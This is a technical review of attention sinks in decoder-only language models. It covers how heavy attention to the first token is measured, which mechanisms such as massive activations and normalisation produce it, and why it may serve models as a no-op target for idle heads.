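# First-Token Attention in Decoder-Only Language Models: Causes and Consequences Outside the Training Domain

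## What first-token attention is and how it is measured

Decoder-only language models, such as GPT-2, Llama, Mistral and Qwen, predict each token (a piece of text) from the tokens before it. A mechanism called attention sets how much each token draws on every earlier one. Researchers find that in most parts of the network, a large share of attention, often more than half, goes to the first token, whether it is a word, a line break or a marker with no meaning. A token that receives attention in this way is usually called an attention sink.

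Because of how attention is calculated, a token can receive a large share of it without having a large influence on the model's output.

### Attention in a decoder-only model

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update for every token and adds it to the token's vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value at a given layer the token's hidden state. Part of the update comes from a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, and the rest comes from attention, the only step that moves information between tokens. Every layer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own learned parameters. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144.

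From each token's hidden state, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To find how much token *i* should draw on token *j*, the head takes the dot product of *i*'s query and *j*'s key, which is large when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions. A function called softmax then converts these scores into attention weights:

$$a_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m=1}^{i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

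Here *d* is the number of entries in a query or key. The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights of token *i* sum to 1. The head's output for token *i* is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. This output then goes through one more learned transformation and is added to the residual stream.

The sum in the denominator stops at *i* because the causal mask lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Every later token can attend to the first token, but the first token can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is always 1 and no later token can change its hidden state.

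The formula also shows that a token can receive a high attention weight and still have little influence on the output. Each token contributes its weight times its value vector, so a weight of 0.9 on a value vector close to zero adds almost nothing.

Models need some further way to represent word order. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token before the first layer, while Llama and Mistral rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, a method called rotary embedding (RoPE). Many models also place a start token, often written BOS for "beginning of sequence", in front of the text. The first token of an input may therefore be a start token or an ordinary word.

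### From "null attention" to "attention sink"

Researchers noticed first-token attention almost as soon as they had tools for viewing attention. In *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models*, Vig (2019) displayed all the heads of GPT-2 small for a single short sentence and found that many of them put all their attention on the first token. Vig interpreted this as a null pattern, which a head produces when the text lacks the linguistic property it responds to, and suggested that models might benefit from a dedicated null position to receive such attention.

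Two months later, Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, measured first-token attention in GPT-2 small. They used sentences from English Wikipedia with an average length of 27.7 tokens, and found that 57% of attention went to the first token on average, and over 97% in some heads. If every token had spread its attention evenly over the tokens available to it, the first would have received about 14%. Heads in the initial layers showed little of this effect. Vig and Belinkov were interested in grammar, so they removed this "null attention" from the data before studying anything else.

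BERT has no causal mask, so each token can attend in both directions, and its attention sink is [SEP], a marker that separates segments of text, rather than the first token. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) reports that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to [SEP], and speculates that this attention is a "no-op", a step in which the head does nothing. For example, one head links direct objects to their verbs, and when it processes words that are not nouns, and so cannot be objects, most of its attention goes to [SEP]. If [SEP] instead gathered a summary of its segment for other heads to read, heads should attend broadly over the segment when they process [SEP], but they direct more than 90% of their attention there to [SEP] tokens. The study also computed gradients, which measure how much the output would shift if a given attention weight changed slightly, and found that the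 gradients for attention to [SEP] were very small from layer 5 onwards. This gradient test is the first evidence in this literature that separates the amount of attention from its effect.

The current name, "attention sink", comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), by Xiao, Tian and colleagues, who found the pattern when a method for saving memory failed. A model that generates text stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, and for very long texts it can save memory by keeping only the most recent ones. Xiao and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens and measured perplexity, a measure of prediction error in which lower is better. Perplexity was 5,158 when the model kept the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it kept the first four tokens of the book and the latest 1,020.

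The size of the collapse follows from softmax. If a head gives 0.9 of its weight to the first token, deleting that token makes the remaining weights grow tenfold, because they must again sum to 1. The other tokens' value vectors then contribute ten times as much to the output, even though the deleted token may have contributed very little. The first token can therefore be essential to the computation while passing on little information, so tests that delete it do not measure what it contributes.

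Xiao and colleagues applied the term "attention sink" to the first few tokens together, because most of their models had no fixed opening token in training and seemed to use several. Even so, the first token accounted for most of the improvement in Llama-2-7B, where restoring it lowered perplexity from 3,360 to 11.9 and restoring the first four lowered it to 9.6. Later research has mostly focused on the first token alone. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, adds the condition that a sink must also carry little information for the task. By this definition, a name that a later question asks about is not a sink, even if it receives a lot of attention.

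### The sink rate

An average such as the 57% for GPT-2 hides how attention is distributed over heads, because a few extreme heads and many moderate ones can produce the same figure. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, count heads instead. For one head and a text of *T* tokens, they first average the weight that all positions give to the first token:

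$$\alpha = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_{i,1}$$

This score lies between 1/*T* and 1. A head counts as a sink head if its score exceeds a threshold ε. The sink rate is the share of all heads, across all layers, that are sink heads. In most of the tests, the threshold is 0.3, the texts have 64 tokens, and the reported rate is the mean over 100 texts.

Suppose a model has three heads. Head A gives the first token a weight of 0.9 at every position after the first. Head B spreads its attention evenly. Head C gives the first token a weight of 0.04 and the rest to other tokens.

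| Head | Weight on the first token at positions 1 to 4 | Score, 4 tokens | Score, 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| B | 1, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| C | 1, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.06 |

On the text of four tokens, heads A and B exceed 0.3, so the sink rate is 67%. Raising the threshold to 0.6 reduces the rate to 33%, and lowering it to 0.25 increases the rate to 100%. If the threshold stays at 0.3 but the text grows to 64 tokens, only head A qualifies and the rate is 33%, although no head has changed its behaviour. The short text inflated the scores for two reasons. The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight of 1 was one of just four values in the average, and attention spread evenly over two or three tokens still gives each a large share. A head that always spreads its attention evenly exceeds 0.3 on any text of nine tokens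 or fewer. It scores only 0.07 at 64 tokens, so a score of 0.3 at that length does indicate a preference for the first token.

In real models, Gu and colleagues likewise found that the rate tends to fall as texts get longer, and that it falls more clearly when the threshold is high. They chose 0.3 because it is strict but not too sensitive to length, and they acknowledge that no principle determines the best threshold. The rate also counts a head at 0.31 the same as a head at 0.99, and it does not measure influence because it is calculated without the value vectors.

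Other studies measure first-token attention differently, so similar percentages can refer to different things. In their survey, Su and colleagues cite a finding that the first token receives the maximum attention in 98% of heads in Llama and other common models. A head that gives 0.2 to the first token and 0.01 to each of eighty others would count towards that figure but not towards the sink rate. Su and colleagues also describe a criterion that defines a sink as a token whose total incoming attention exceeds the average token's by a large factor, for example 1,000. Each token's attention weights sum to 1, so the average total is exactly 1, and no token can receive a total greater than the number of tokens in the text. As written, the criterion with a factor of 1,000 could never find a sink in the 64-token texts of Gu and colleagues, although nearly every head of some models passes the sink-rate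 test on those texts. Figures from different set-ups therefore cannot be compared, and a change in the sink rate is meaningful only if the threshold and text length stayed the same.

### What "regardless of content" rests on

Several pieces of evidence, of unequal strength, support the claim that the first token draws attention regardless of its content. Xiao and colleagues tested this by replacing the four initial tokens in memory with line breaks. The line breaks still drew heavy attention, and perplexity was 5.60, close to the 5.40 measured with the original tokens. This suggests that the tokens' position matters more than their meaning. The experiment is a strong test of whether the opening tokens need particular content, but the rest of the text was still an ordinary book.

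Gu and colleagues measured the sink rate on meaningless input made of 64 tokens drawn at random from each model's vocabulary. The table gives these rates alongside those for natural text and those of chat models, which were trained further on instructions and answers.

| Model | Natural text (%) | Random tokens (%) | Chat version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0 | 70.3 | – |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5 | 75.2 | 88.3 |
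| Llama-2-7B | 92.5 | 90.1 | 92.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | 91.7 | – | 90.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.0 | 91.2 | 98.9 |

Most sink heads evidently do not need sensible text. Without it, the sink rate falls by barely two points in Llama-2-7B but by 22 points in Mistral-7B, as if nearly a quarter of Mistral-7B's sink heads had dropped below the threshold. "Regardless of content" is therefore a fair description of the overall pattern but too strong for every head in every model. When the input is one token repeated throughout, the description fails completely for Mistral-7B and the two Llama models tested, whose sink rates fall to zero.

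First-token attention varies little with the subject and style of ordinary text. The Pile, a public collection of training text, has 17 domains, including program code, patents, court opinions, mathematics exercises, parliamentary proceedings, chat logs and company emails. Gu and colleagues took 100 samples from each domain and measured four models on them. The rates were similar across domains at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3, with small fluctuations at 0.4. Developers train language models on all these kinds of text, so the comparison shows only that the pattern does not depend on genre within familiar material. The results with random tokens are better evidence about unfamiliar input.

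In many models the first token is nearly always the start token, so the attention it receives could come from the token itself rather than its position. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) separated the two in three models whose software adds a start token, by swapping that token with the one in 16th place. In Llama-2-7B the sink measure for the first position barely changed, from 0.932 to 0.918, even though an ordinary token now stood there. A sink also formed at the start token in its new place. Position alone is therefore enough to produce a sink, and the start token can also produce one outside the first position, although the strength of both effects differs between models. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that beyond one particular layer, the first token's hidden state points in almost the same direction for every input, which fits the finding that changing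 the first token has little effect.

First-token attention develops before instruction training, as the last column of the table shows. Three of the four chat models score within one point of their base versions, while Mistral-7B scores nine points lower. Gu and colleagues judge the effect of instruction training insignificant, which is reasonable for the Llama models but slightly understates the drop in Mistral. They also found that the sink heads are in much the same places in the network before and after this training, with fewer of them in the early layers.

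### Newer and different models

A model does not have to be large or a pure transformer to develop sinks. The same study found them in Pythia-14M, which has only 14 million parameters, and in Jamba, a hybrid in which only 4 of 32 layers use attention and the rest pass information along by a different mechanism. The sink rate across the attention layers was about 88% in both Jamba versions tested.

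*Before Attention Sinks Form* (Yang and Song, 2026) is the broadest check on models released since then. For each layer, Yang and Song averaged each head's weight on the first token, leaving out the first 16 positions to remove the inflation that short texts cause. They then recorded the first layer in which at least half of the heads exceeded 0.3. Six of their eight models show the familiar pattern, though the sink forms at different layers. In Llama 3.1-8B it is present from the first layer measured, and in Gemma 3-12B it appears early and strengthens later. It often forms near layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B, and mainly near layer 3 or layer 7 in Qwen3-8B. Two models from the Chinese GLM family form theirs later, and in one of them, GLM-Z1-32B, the sink appears and disappears from layer to layer.

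These onsets depend on the measurement settings more in some models than in others. Yang and Song repeated the measurement with 24 combinations of thresholds and starting positions. The median onset was always layer 4 for Qwen2.5 and layer 7 for Qwen3, but it ranged from layer 6 to layer 11 for GLM-Z1. Some texts also produce no sink by this standard. Of 500 Wikipedia texts of 256 tokens each, all met the criterion in Qwen3 and 429 did in Qwen2.5.

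The remaining two models do not fit the measure. GPT-OSS-20B alternates between layers with full attention and layers with a sliding window, in which a token can attend only to recent tokens. Later tokens in the sliding-window layers cannot attend to the first token, so Yang and Song measured the model's sinks only in full-attention layers. In Qwen3.6-27B, sink-like states appear, disappear and reappear from layer to layer, and no single layer marks a lasting onset. A low score on the ordinary measure could therefore mean that a model no longer attends heavily to the first token, or only that the measure assumes a design the model no longer has.

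First-token attention clearly persists in models newer than those in which Xiao and colleagues named it. It is harder to tell whether it has weakened, because the layer where it begins cannot be converted into a sink rate, and outsiders cannot measure it in closed models without access to their attention weights. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) found no published figures for first-token attention even for the models advertised as having the longest context windows.

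## How the model marks the first token

A decoder-only model applies the same weights at every position, so the causal mask is often the only part of the design that treats the first token differently. The model still learns to give this token a hidden state unlike any other. In Llama-type models, the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output differs from those of later tokens. A few neurons in an early feed-forward network respond to this difference by writing a very large value, called a massive activation, into the token's hidden state. Normalisation in the next layer then turns this hidden state into almost the same vector for every input. The key that a head computes from that vector points in a direction that most later queries share.

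GPT-2 produces a similar result in a different way. Researchers disagree about which step causes the sink, and recent experiments suggest that the massive activation is not essential.

### Attention without averaging

The first token's attention weight on itself is 1, so its attention output contains only its own value vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that, for this token, the attention step reduces to multiplication by a matrix that is the same for every prompt. A later token's output mixes several value vectors, and the differences between them partly cancel out.

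Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, estimate the size of this effect with a simplified model. They assume that every value vector has length 1 and the same cosine α with a common axis, but otherwise points in a random direction. If a token has attention weights $p_i$, the expected squared length of its attention output *c* is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|c\|^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

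For the first token the sum is 1, so the length is also 1. For a token that spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens, the sum is 0.1. With α = 0.5, the squared length falls to 0.325 and the length to 0.57.

Real models show the same trend. In Llama-3.1-8B without a start token, the average length of the first layer's attention output falls from 0.87 for the first token to 0.66 for the ninth and 0.59 for the sixty-fifth. However, the average for the second token is 0.82, and in Llama-3.2-1B the averages for the first two tokens are 1.04 and 1.03. Length alone therefore seems a poor way to tell the first token from the second.

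Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, propose instead that variance marks the first token. They gave Llama-2-7B sequences of random tokens and measured how much each entry of the attention output varied from one input to the next. The variation was greatest at the first position and dropped sharply after it, because averaging cancels out much of what distinguishes one input from another.

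They then tested whether this difference causes the sink. In one experiment, they changed the mask so that the token at index 10 could attend only to itself, and it became a new sink. In another, they left the mask alone and exaggerated the way that token's attention output *o* differed from the average output μ:

$$o' = \mu + \lambda\,(o - \mu)$$

Attention to the token rose as λ increased. Multiplying the whole output by λ instead produced no sink, which rules out the explanation that any large attention output attracts attention. Both interventions also worked in Llama-3-8B.

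The two accounts are more compatible than their descriptions suggest. In Peng and colleagues' model, averaging shrinks only the part of the output that does not lie along the common axis. This part varies between inputs and accounts for all of the first token's extra length. It is also the part that Li and colleagues amplified. However, Peng and colleagues describe the first token's attention output as unusually stable in direction across inputs, while Li and colleagues find it unusually variable. The formula supports Li and colleagues' description, because averaging pulls later outputs towards the common axis and leaves the first token's output further from it. The first token's hidden state does become stable in direction, but only after feed-forward networks have processed it.

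A feed-forward network can distinguish the first token from later ones as early as the first layer. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found that after LLaMA-2's first attention layer, the hidden states of first tokens and later tokens occupy separate regions. Neuron 912 in the first feed-forward network separates the two groups perfectly. They attribute this to the layer's attention heads, where a token's query and key are nearly at right angles, so each token tends to attend to tokens other than itself. The first token can attend only to itself, which gives it a distinctive output.

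On this account, the first layer detects a token that has no different tokens to attend to. The layer has no direct measure of position, so a long repetition of one word can trigger the same response. Yona and colleagues observed this behaviour only in LLaMA-2, but the next stage of their mechanism, in which a few neurons enlarge the marked token's hidden state, also occurs in LLaMA-1, Llama-3 and Mistral.

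### The massive activation

A feed-forward network in a Llama-type model computes two sets of numbers from its input *h*, multiplies them entry by entry, and converts the products back into an update for the hidden state:

$$F(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot W_{\text{up}}h\big)$$

Each product is the output of one neuron. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. If a neuron's gate weights and up weights point in nearly the same direction *s*, its output for a matching input is roughly proportional to $(s\cdot h)^2$. Tripling $s\cdot h$ then makes the output about nine times as large.

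Sun and colleagues call this arrangement a "directional quadratic amplifier". In Llama-2-7B, all the hidden-state entries that become massive respond to nearly the same direction. A token that matches this direction makes them all massive at once, in almost fixed proportions, while most other tokens barely match it.

Three groups traced the massive activation in Llama-2-7B to the feed-forward network of layer 1 (counting from 0). Yona and colleagues identified neuron 7890 by looking for the neurons that added the largest vectors to the start token's hidden state, and Li and colleagues identified the same neuron by looking for unusually large weights. Li and colleagues also found that only the first token strongly matches the neuron's gate weights, and that the neuron's output goes mostly to a few entries of the hidden state, such as entry 2533. Sun and colleagues analysed the weight matrices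 as a whole and located the amplifier in the same network.

Yona and colleagues also tested these "sink neurons" by setting the output of neurons 7890 and 10411 to zero. This substantially shrank the unusually long hidden states at the start token and at repeated words. They found similar results with one neuron in LLaMA-1 and two each in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The experiment is good evidence that a few neurons produce the massive activation. It does not show how much of the sink depends on those neurons, because they measured the length of hidden states and not attention weights.

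The amplifier responds to almost any token in the first position, so the marking depends very little on the token's identity. Sun and colleagues tried every token in the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models as the first token, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of them produced massive activations. The same tokens rarely did so later in a text. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed during training. This test covers far more first tokens than that of Xiao and colleagues, who replaced the opening words with line breaks. Full stops and line breaks can also produce massive activations later in a text, because they attend heavily to themselves in the early layers and so resemble a first token.

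The activation stays in the residual stream through the middle layers because the values each layer adds to the affected entries are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the activation itself. Near the end of the network, one or a few layers add values of similar size and opposite sign, which returns the hidden state to the normal range.

The size of the activation also protects the token's direction. Suppose that a small change δ, from a later layer or a training update, alters a hidden state *x* whose typical entry has size *r*. Peng and colleagues show that the normalised vector then changes by approximately

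$$\frac{\delta_{\perp}}{r}$$

where $\delta_{\perp}$ is the part of the change at right angles to *x*. If the hidden state is 100 times larger, the same change turns it about 100 times less. This may explain why training favours such extreme values, since a large hidden state gives every later layer a stable target.

### From massive activation to fixed key

Llama-type models normalise hidden states before each attention step and each feed-forward step. Apart from a set of learned scaling factors, the operation divides a vector *h* with *d* entries by its length:

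$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\;\frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

RMSNorm changes the overall size of an ordinary token's hidden state but keeps its pattern. If the token has a massive activation, RMSNorm shrinks the remaining entries to nearly zero. For example, the hidden states (1000, 3, −2, 5) and (1000, −4, 6, 1) have little in common in their last three entries, but both become (2, 0, 0, 0) to within about 0.01.

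Li and colleagues measured this effect in layer 2 of Llama-2-7B, where the sink first appears. After normalisation, entry 2533 of the first token's hidden state had a magnitude of 1.26, about 260 times the average of 0.0048. To compute the key, the head multiplies this vector by its key matrix. With only one substantial entry, the result is close to a scaled copy of a single row of that matrix:

$$k_1 \approx \pm\sqrt{d}\;(W_K)_{c}$$

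Here *c* is the index of the massive entry. The model's weights almost completely determine this key, so it changes little with the text. Sun and colleagues therefore describe massive activations as "implicit parameters". A head can learn one key for the first token that works for nearly every input.

Whether a head becomes a sink head depends on its queries. Sun and colleagues found that the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the fixed key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens in sink heads, but not in other heads. Li and colleagues similarly found that in some heads of layer 2, the fixed key lines up with the main direction of the query matrix, and nearly every token's query has a positive dot product with it.

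Head size, the number of entries in each key, also affects the sink, probably because a head needs enough room to keep the fixed key apart from the others. Sun and colleagues trained several 7-billion-parameter models from scratch. With 32 heads per layer, increasing the head size from 8 to 128 entries raised the sink rate from 4.1% to 46.0%, but it also made the attention layers larger. When they kept the total size fixed, the rate still rose with head size, from 11.0% with 512 heads of 8 entries to 46.0% with 32 heads of 128.

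### Why a small key can win

The dot product behind each attention score equals the lengths of the query and the key multiplied by the cosine of the angle θ between them:

$$q_i\cdot k_j = \|q_i\|\,\|k_j\|\cos\theta_{ij}$$

In the middle layers of GPT-2 small, the first token's key is much shorter than those of later tokens, but its angle to the queries still gives it a higher attention score. Gu and colleagues found that the angles between the first token's key and the queries of other tokens are typically small, so the cosine is high. In GPT-2 small, the longer keys of later tokens often point away from the queries, so their extra length makes their scores more negative.

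Suppose that a query has length 10. The first key has length 3 and a cosine of 0.6 with the query, so its score is 18. Twenty other keys have length 12 and a cosine of −0.1, so each scores −12. A head of dimension 64 divides the scores by 8, which leaves the first token's score 3.75 higher than each of the others. After softmax, the first token has about 43 times the weight of any other token and receives 68% of the attention, even though its key is only a quarter as long.

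This arrangement works only if many queries share a direction. In GPT-2 small they do, partly because the hidden states of different tokens are already similar, with cosine similarities that can exceed 0.5. The model's largest massive activation, in dimension 447 of the hidden state, reaches about 3,000. From layer 4 on, almost every query has a positive dot product with the part of the key that comes from this dimension.

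An intervention confirms that the dimension influences attention. Increasing the first token's value in dimension 447 by 0.1, just after normalisation, raised attention to that token in 99.9% of heads and positions in layers 4 to 11. Decreasing the value had the opposite effect. The test used one short prompt and small changes, so it shows that the sink is sensitive to the massive activation, but not that the sink would disappear without that activation.

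The first token's value vectors also have unusually small norms in GPT-2 small's middle layers. Attention to the first token therefore adds little to a head's output. This fits Gu and colleagues' conclusion that the sink stores surplus attention without contributing to the value computation.

### The different route in GPT-2

GPT-2 can detect the first token directly from its learned position vector. Each of the model's attention heads also adds a fixed vector, called a query bias, to every query. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) shows how the position vector and the query biases combine.

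Write $x_i$ for the hidden state of the token that attends, $x_j$ for the hidden state that it attends to, and $b_Q$ and $b_K$ for the query and key biases. The score is then

$$(x_iW_Q+b_Q)\cdot(x_jW_K+b_K)$$

Expanding the dot product of the query and key gives four terms, one of which is $b_Q\cdot(x_jW_K)$. This term does not depend on $x_i$, so it changes the score of token *j* by the same amount for every token that attends to it. In most of the deeper layers, it is exceptionally large for the first token. The first feed-forward network turns the first position vector into massive activations in the entries of the hidden state that most affect this term.

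Ran-Milo and colleagues changed parts of this circuit and measured the average attention to the first token in layers 4 to 11. They used 300 inputs of 40 tokens each, split equally among film reviews, mathematics problems and program code. They counted only attention from tokens in the second half of each input. If that attention were spread evenly, the first token would receive an average of about 0.034.

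| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Give the first token the second position vector | 0.017 |
| Swap the first two tokens' position signals after the first feed-forward network has transformed them | 0.035 |
| Make the same swap with the untransformed position vectors | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's word embedding to zero | 0.561 |
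| Skip all feed-forward networks | 0.283 |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| Zero the three parts of the key matrices that read the massive activations | 0.367 |
| Zero three random parts of the key matrices | 0.563 |

In GPT-2, the extra attention to the first token depends almost entirely on its position vector, and the word itself makes no difference. When the first token is given the second position vector, it receives less attention than it would under an even spread, even though it can still attend only to itself. The causal mask alone therefore does not produce the sink. Without any position vectors, the first token still gets about three times the even share, so the mask may provide a weak signal.

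Nearly half of the attention to the first token remains without query biases, and about half without feed-forward networks. These components strengthen the sink considerably, but other parts of the model must also contribute to it. Ran-Milo and colleagues describe every component as necessary, which is too strong for these two.

Models with rotary embeddings cannot use the same circuit. Their hidden states contain no position vector, so the early layers have to identify the first token from the effects of the mask. Many of these models also lack query biases. Ran-Milo and colleagues suggest that a constant feature of the hidden states could replace the bias, since the query matrix would turn it into a constant part of every query. They also note that other studies have found sinks in models without query biases, in models without feed-forward networks and in models without position information.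 They conclude that no single circuit produces the sink in every architecture.

### Competing accounts of the origin

Some researchers trace the sink to an asymmetry that exists before training. A network with random weights spreads its attention roughly evenly, so later tokens average over many value vectors while the first token does not. Li and colleagues draw on earlier work about such biases at random initialisation.

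The sink itself takes much longer to develop. Peng and colleagues trained models of about 1 billion parameters and found that after 20 billion tokens of text, the sink rate was 36% with a start token and 10% without one. After 100 billion tokens, the rates were 77% and 80%. They attribute the slower early growth without a start token to a conflict between predicting the second token, which requires information about the first token's identity, and forming the sink, which requires discarding that information. With a start token, the prediction at the first position is the same for every text, so it interferes less with the sink.

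The initial asymmetry therefore provides a signal for training, but the model has to learn the rest of the mechanism. Li and colleagues' measurements in Llama-2-7B support this view. They found that the matrix that processes attention outputs tends to give larger weights to the entries in which first tokens vary most, with an average rank correlation of 0.32. Random weights would give a correlation near zero.

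The accounts also differ on where the model marks the first token. Peng and colleagues describe a "P0-Sink Circuit" made up of the first two layers, in which the model identifies and then amplifies the first token. In Llama-3.1-8B without a start token, the first token's hidden state points in nearly the same direction for every input by the end of the second layer.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* attributes massive activations to one "Massive Emergence Layer", which is layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. Before this layer, the first token's hidden state is about as large as those of other tokens. The normalisation step before the layer's feed-forward network then enlarges the first token more than the others, because the token's largest entries are multiplied by large learned scaling factors. The feed-forward network does most of the remaining amplification, and the token's values grow several hundredfold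 within the layer.

These descriptions differ mostly because the models differ. Sun and colleagues locate the amplifier in the second layer of Llama-2-7B and the seventh layer of Qwen3-8B. The Qwen3-8B result fits the onset near layer 7 that Yang and Song measured. Some models have no single amplifying layer. Qwen2.5-7B needs two feed-forward networks to produce its massive activations. In Gemma-2-2B, which has an extra normalisation step after each block, these activations grow gradually throughout the network.

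The two-layer circuit has exceptions too, even among models with rotary embeddings. Peng and colleagues found that Mistral-7B depends almost entirely on the start token itself. They attribute this to training with a sliding window, which often hid the first token from later ones.

A more important disagreement is whether massive activations cause the sink. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* argues that they do, because heavy attention to the first token appears in the layers after the activation emerges. In its experiments, masking the entries of the first token's hidden state that have large scaling factors weakened the sink. However, the paper also reports a sink in layer 7, the same layer where the activation emerges. Attention comes before the feed-forward network within a layer, so this sink forms before the massive activation does. The paper argues that the first token's direction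 is already rigid by then, which would mean that a fixed direction can produce a sink before the hidden state becomes very large.

### Whether massive activations are necessary

To test causation, Sun and colleagues changed how models normalise their hidden states. They trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and compared the standard design with three alternatives.

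| Normalisation | Sink rate (%) | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, before each block | 46.0 | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra step after each block | 44.7 | 520 | 9.8 |
| Extra step after each block, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 42.0 | 92 | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh, which limits each entry separately | 61.0 | 153 | 10.0 |

The extra step limits how much any block can add to the residual stream, so extreme values build up less easily. DynamicTanh processes each entry separately, so one huge entry cannot shrink the others and a massive activation loses its usual function. In the last two models, massive activations fell by a factor of 25 or more, but the sink rate dropped by only four points in one and rose by 15 points in the other.

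Larger activations do not necessarily produce stronger sinks. When Sun and colleagues trained the standard model without weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, the largest activation more than tripled to 12,275, but the sink rate fell to 33.8%.

In another design, Peng and colleagues reserved a small set of hidden-state entries for the first token and set them to zero for every other token. The model had already set the first token's remaining entries to zero, so the token could have a distinctive key without suppressing them. This method reduced extreme values more than any other they tested, but at one training setting it raised the sink rate from 54% to 71%.

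A small experiment with the GPT-2 architecture supports the same conclusion. Each layer had a learned vector, "bos_override", that replaced the start token's hidden state after the feed-forward step, so the ordinary weights no longer had to produce the sink. The entries of these vectors stayed between −3 and 3, and later tokens still gave substantial attention to the start token. The vectors were also sparse, with most of their size in a few entries, so after normalisation they could work much like a massive activation. This suggests that the sink needs the distinctive pattern but not the extreme size. The evidence is weaker than that from the larger experiments, because the ordinary models trained from scratch for comparison became unstable after about 8 billion tokens.

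These experiments show that a model can learn a sink without massive activations if its design allows another method, but not that an existing model would keep its sink if its massive activations were removed. In the closest test of that question, Ran-Milo and colleagues stopped GPT-2's key matrices from reading the three entries with massive activations. Attention to the first token fell by about a third, so in that model the massive activations contribute substantially to the sink but are not its only source. It is less clear what replaces massive activations in models that never develop them. Sun and colleagues observed that the DynamicTanh model still treats the first token as a stable reference point, but they did not identify the circuit it uses.

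## Why attending to an uninformative token is useful to the model

Models of very different designs learn during training to attend to the first token, without being programmed to. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) infer from this in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that the pattern must help models process text. The inference is plausible but not certain, because training can also produce patterns that neither help nor hurt.

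Researchers have proposed two main benefits. On the no-op account, the first token is a harmless place for an attention head to put its weight when the text contains nothing useful to fetch. On the over-mixing account, attention to the first token limits the spread of information between tokens, which keeps their hidden states distinct in a deep network. The accounts overlap, since a head that does nothing also avoids mixing information between tokens, but the no-op account has stronger experimental support.

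### A harmless target for idle heads

Because softmax weights must sum to 1, a head with nothing useful to fetch still has to put its weight somewhere. If it gives ten tokens the same score, it adds the average of ten irrelevant value vectors to the current token's hidden state. Now suppose that the first token has a score of 5 and the other nine have scores of 0. The first token's weight is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5+9e^0}=\frac{148.4}{157.4}\approx 0.94$$

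and each of the others gets about 0.6%. If the first token's value vector has length 0.1 and the others have length 1, the head's output has a length of at most 0.15. If the nine other tokens shared all the attention, the length could reach 1.

This works only if the sink's value vector is short. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, calculate how short it has to be. If the sink receives a weight of at least 1 − ε, no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$, and the head's output is no longer than δ, then the sink's value vector $v_s$ must satisfy

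$$\|v_s\|\le\frac{\delta+\varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

In the example, ε is 0.057, so keeping the output within 0.01 requires the first token's value vector to be no longer than about 0.07. Real models fit this requirement. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors in Llama-3-8B are much shorter than those of other tokens. The same is true in the middle layers of GPT-2 small.

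A fixed advantage in score gives the first token a smaller share of attention as the text gets longer. If the first token has a score of 5 and all other tokens have scores of 0, it receives half of the attention when there are 148 other tokens and 13% when there are 1,000. Barbero and colleagues therefore describe heads of this kind as reliable only on inputs similar to the training data.

One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token. Barbero and colleagues compare the head to an "if-else" statement. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token the shortest, so the head makes a large update after an apostrophe and almost none otherwise.

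A head can also switch between active and dormant depending on the type of text. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes a head in Llama-2-7B that Guo, Pai and colleagues identified in 2024. The head attends to many different tokens in program code, but puts its weight on the first token in Wikipedia articles. Guo and colleagues call this an active-dormant head. Such heads are compatible with the nearly constant sink rates across the Pile's domains, because some could become active on a new kind of text while others become dormant.

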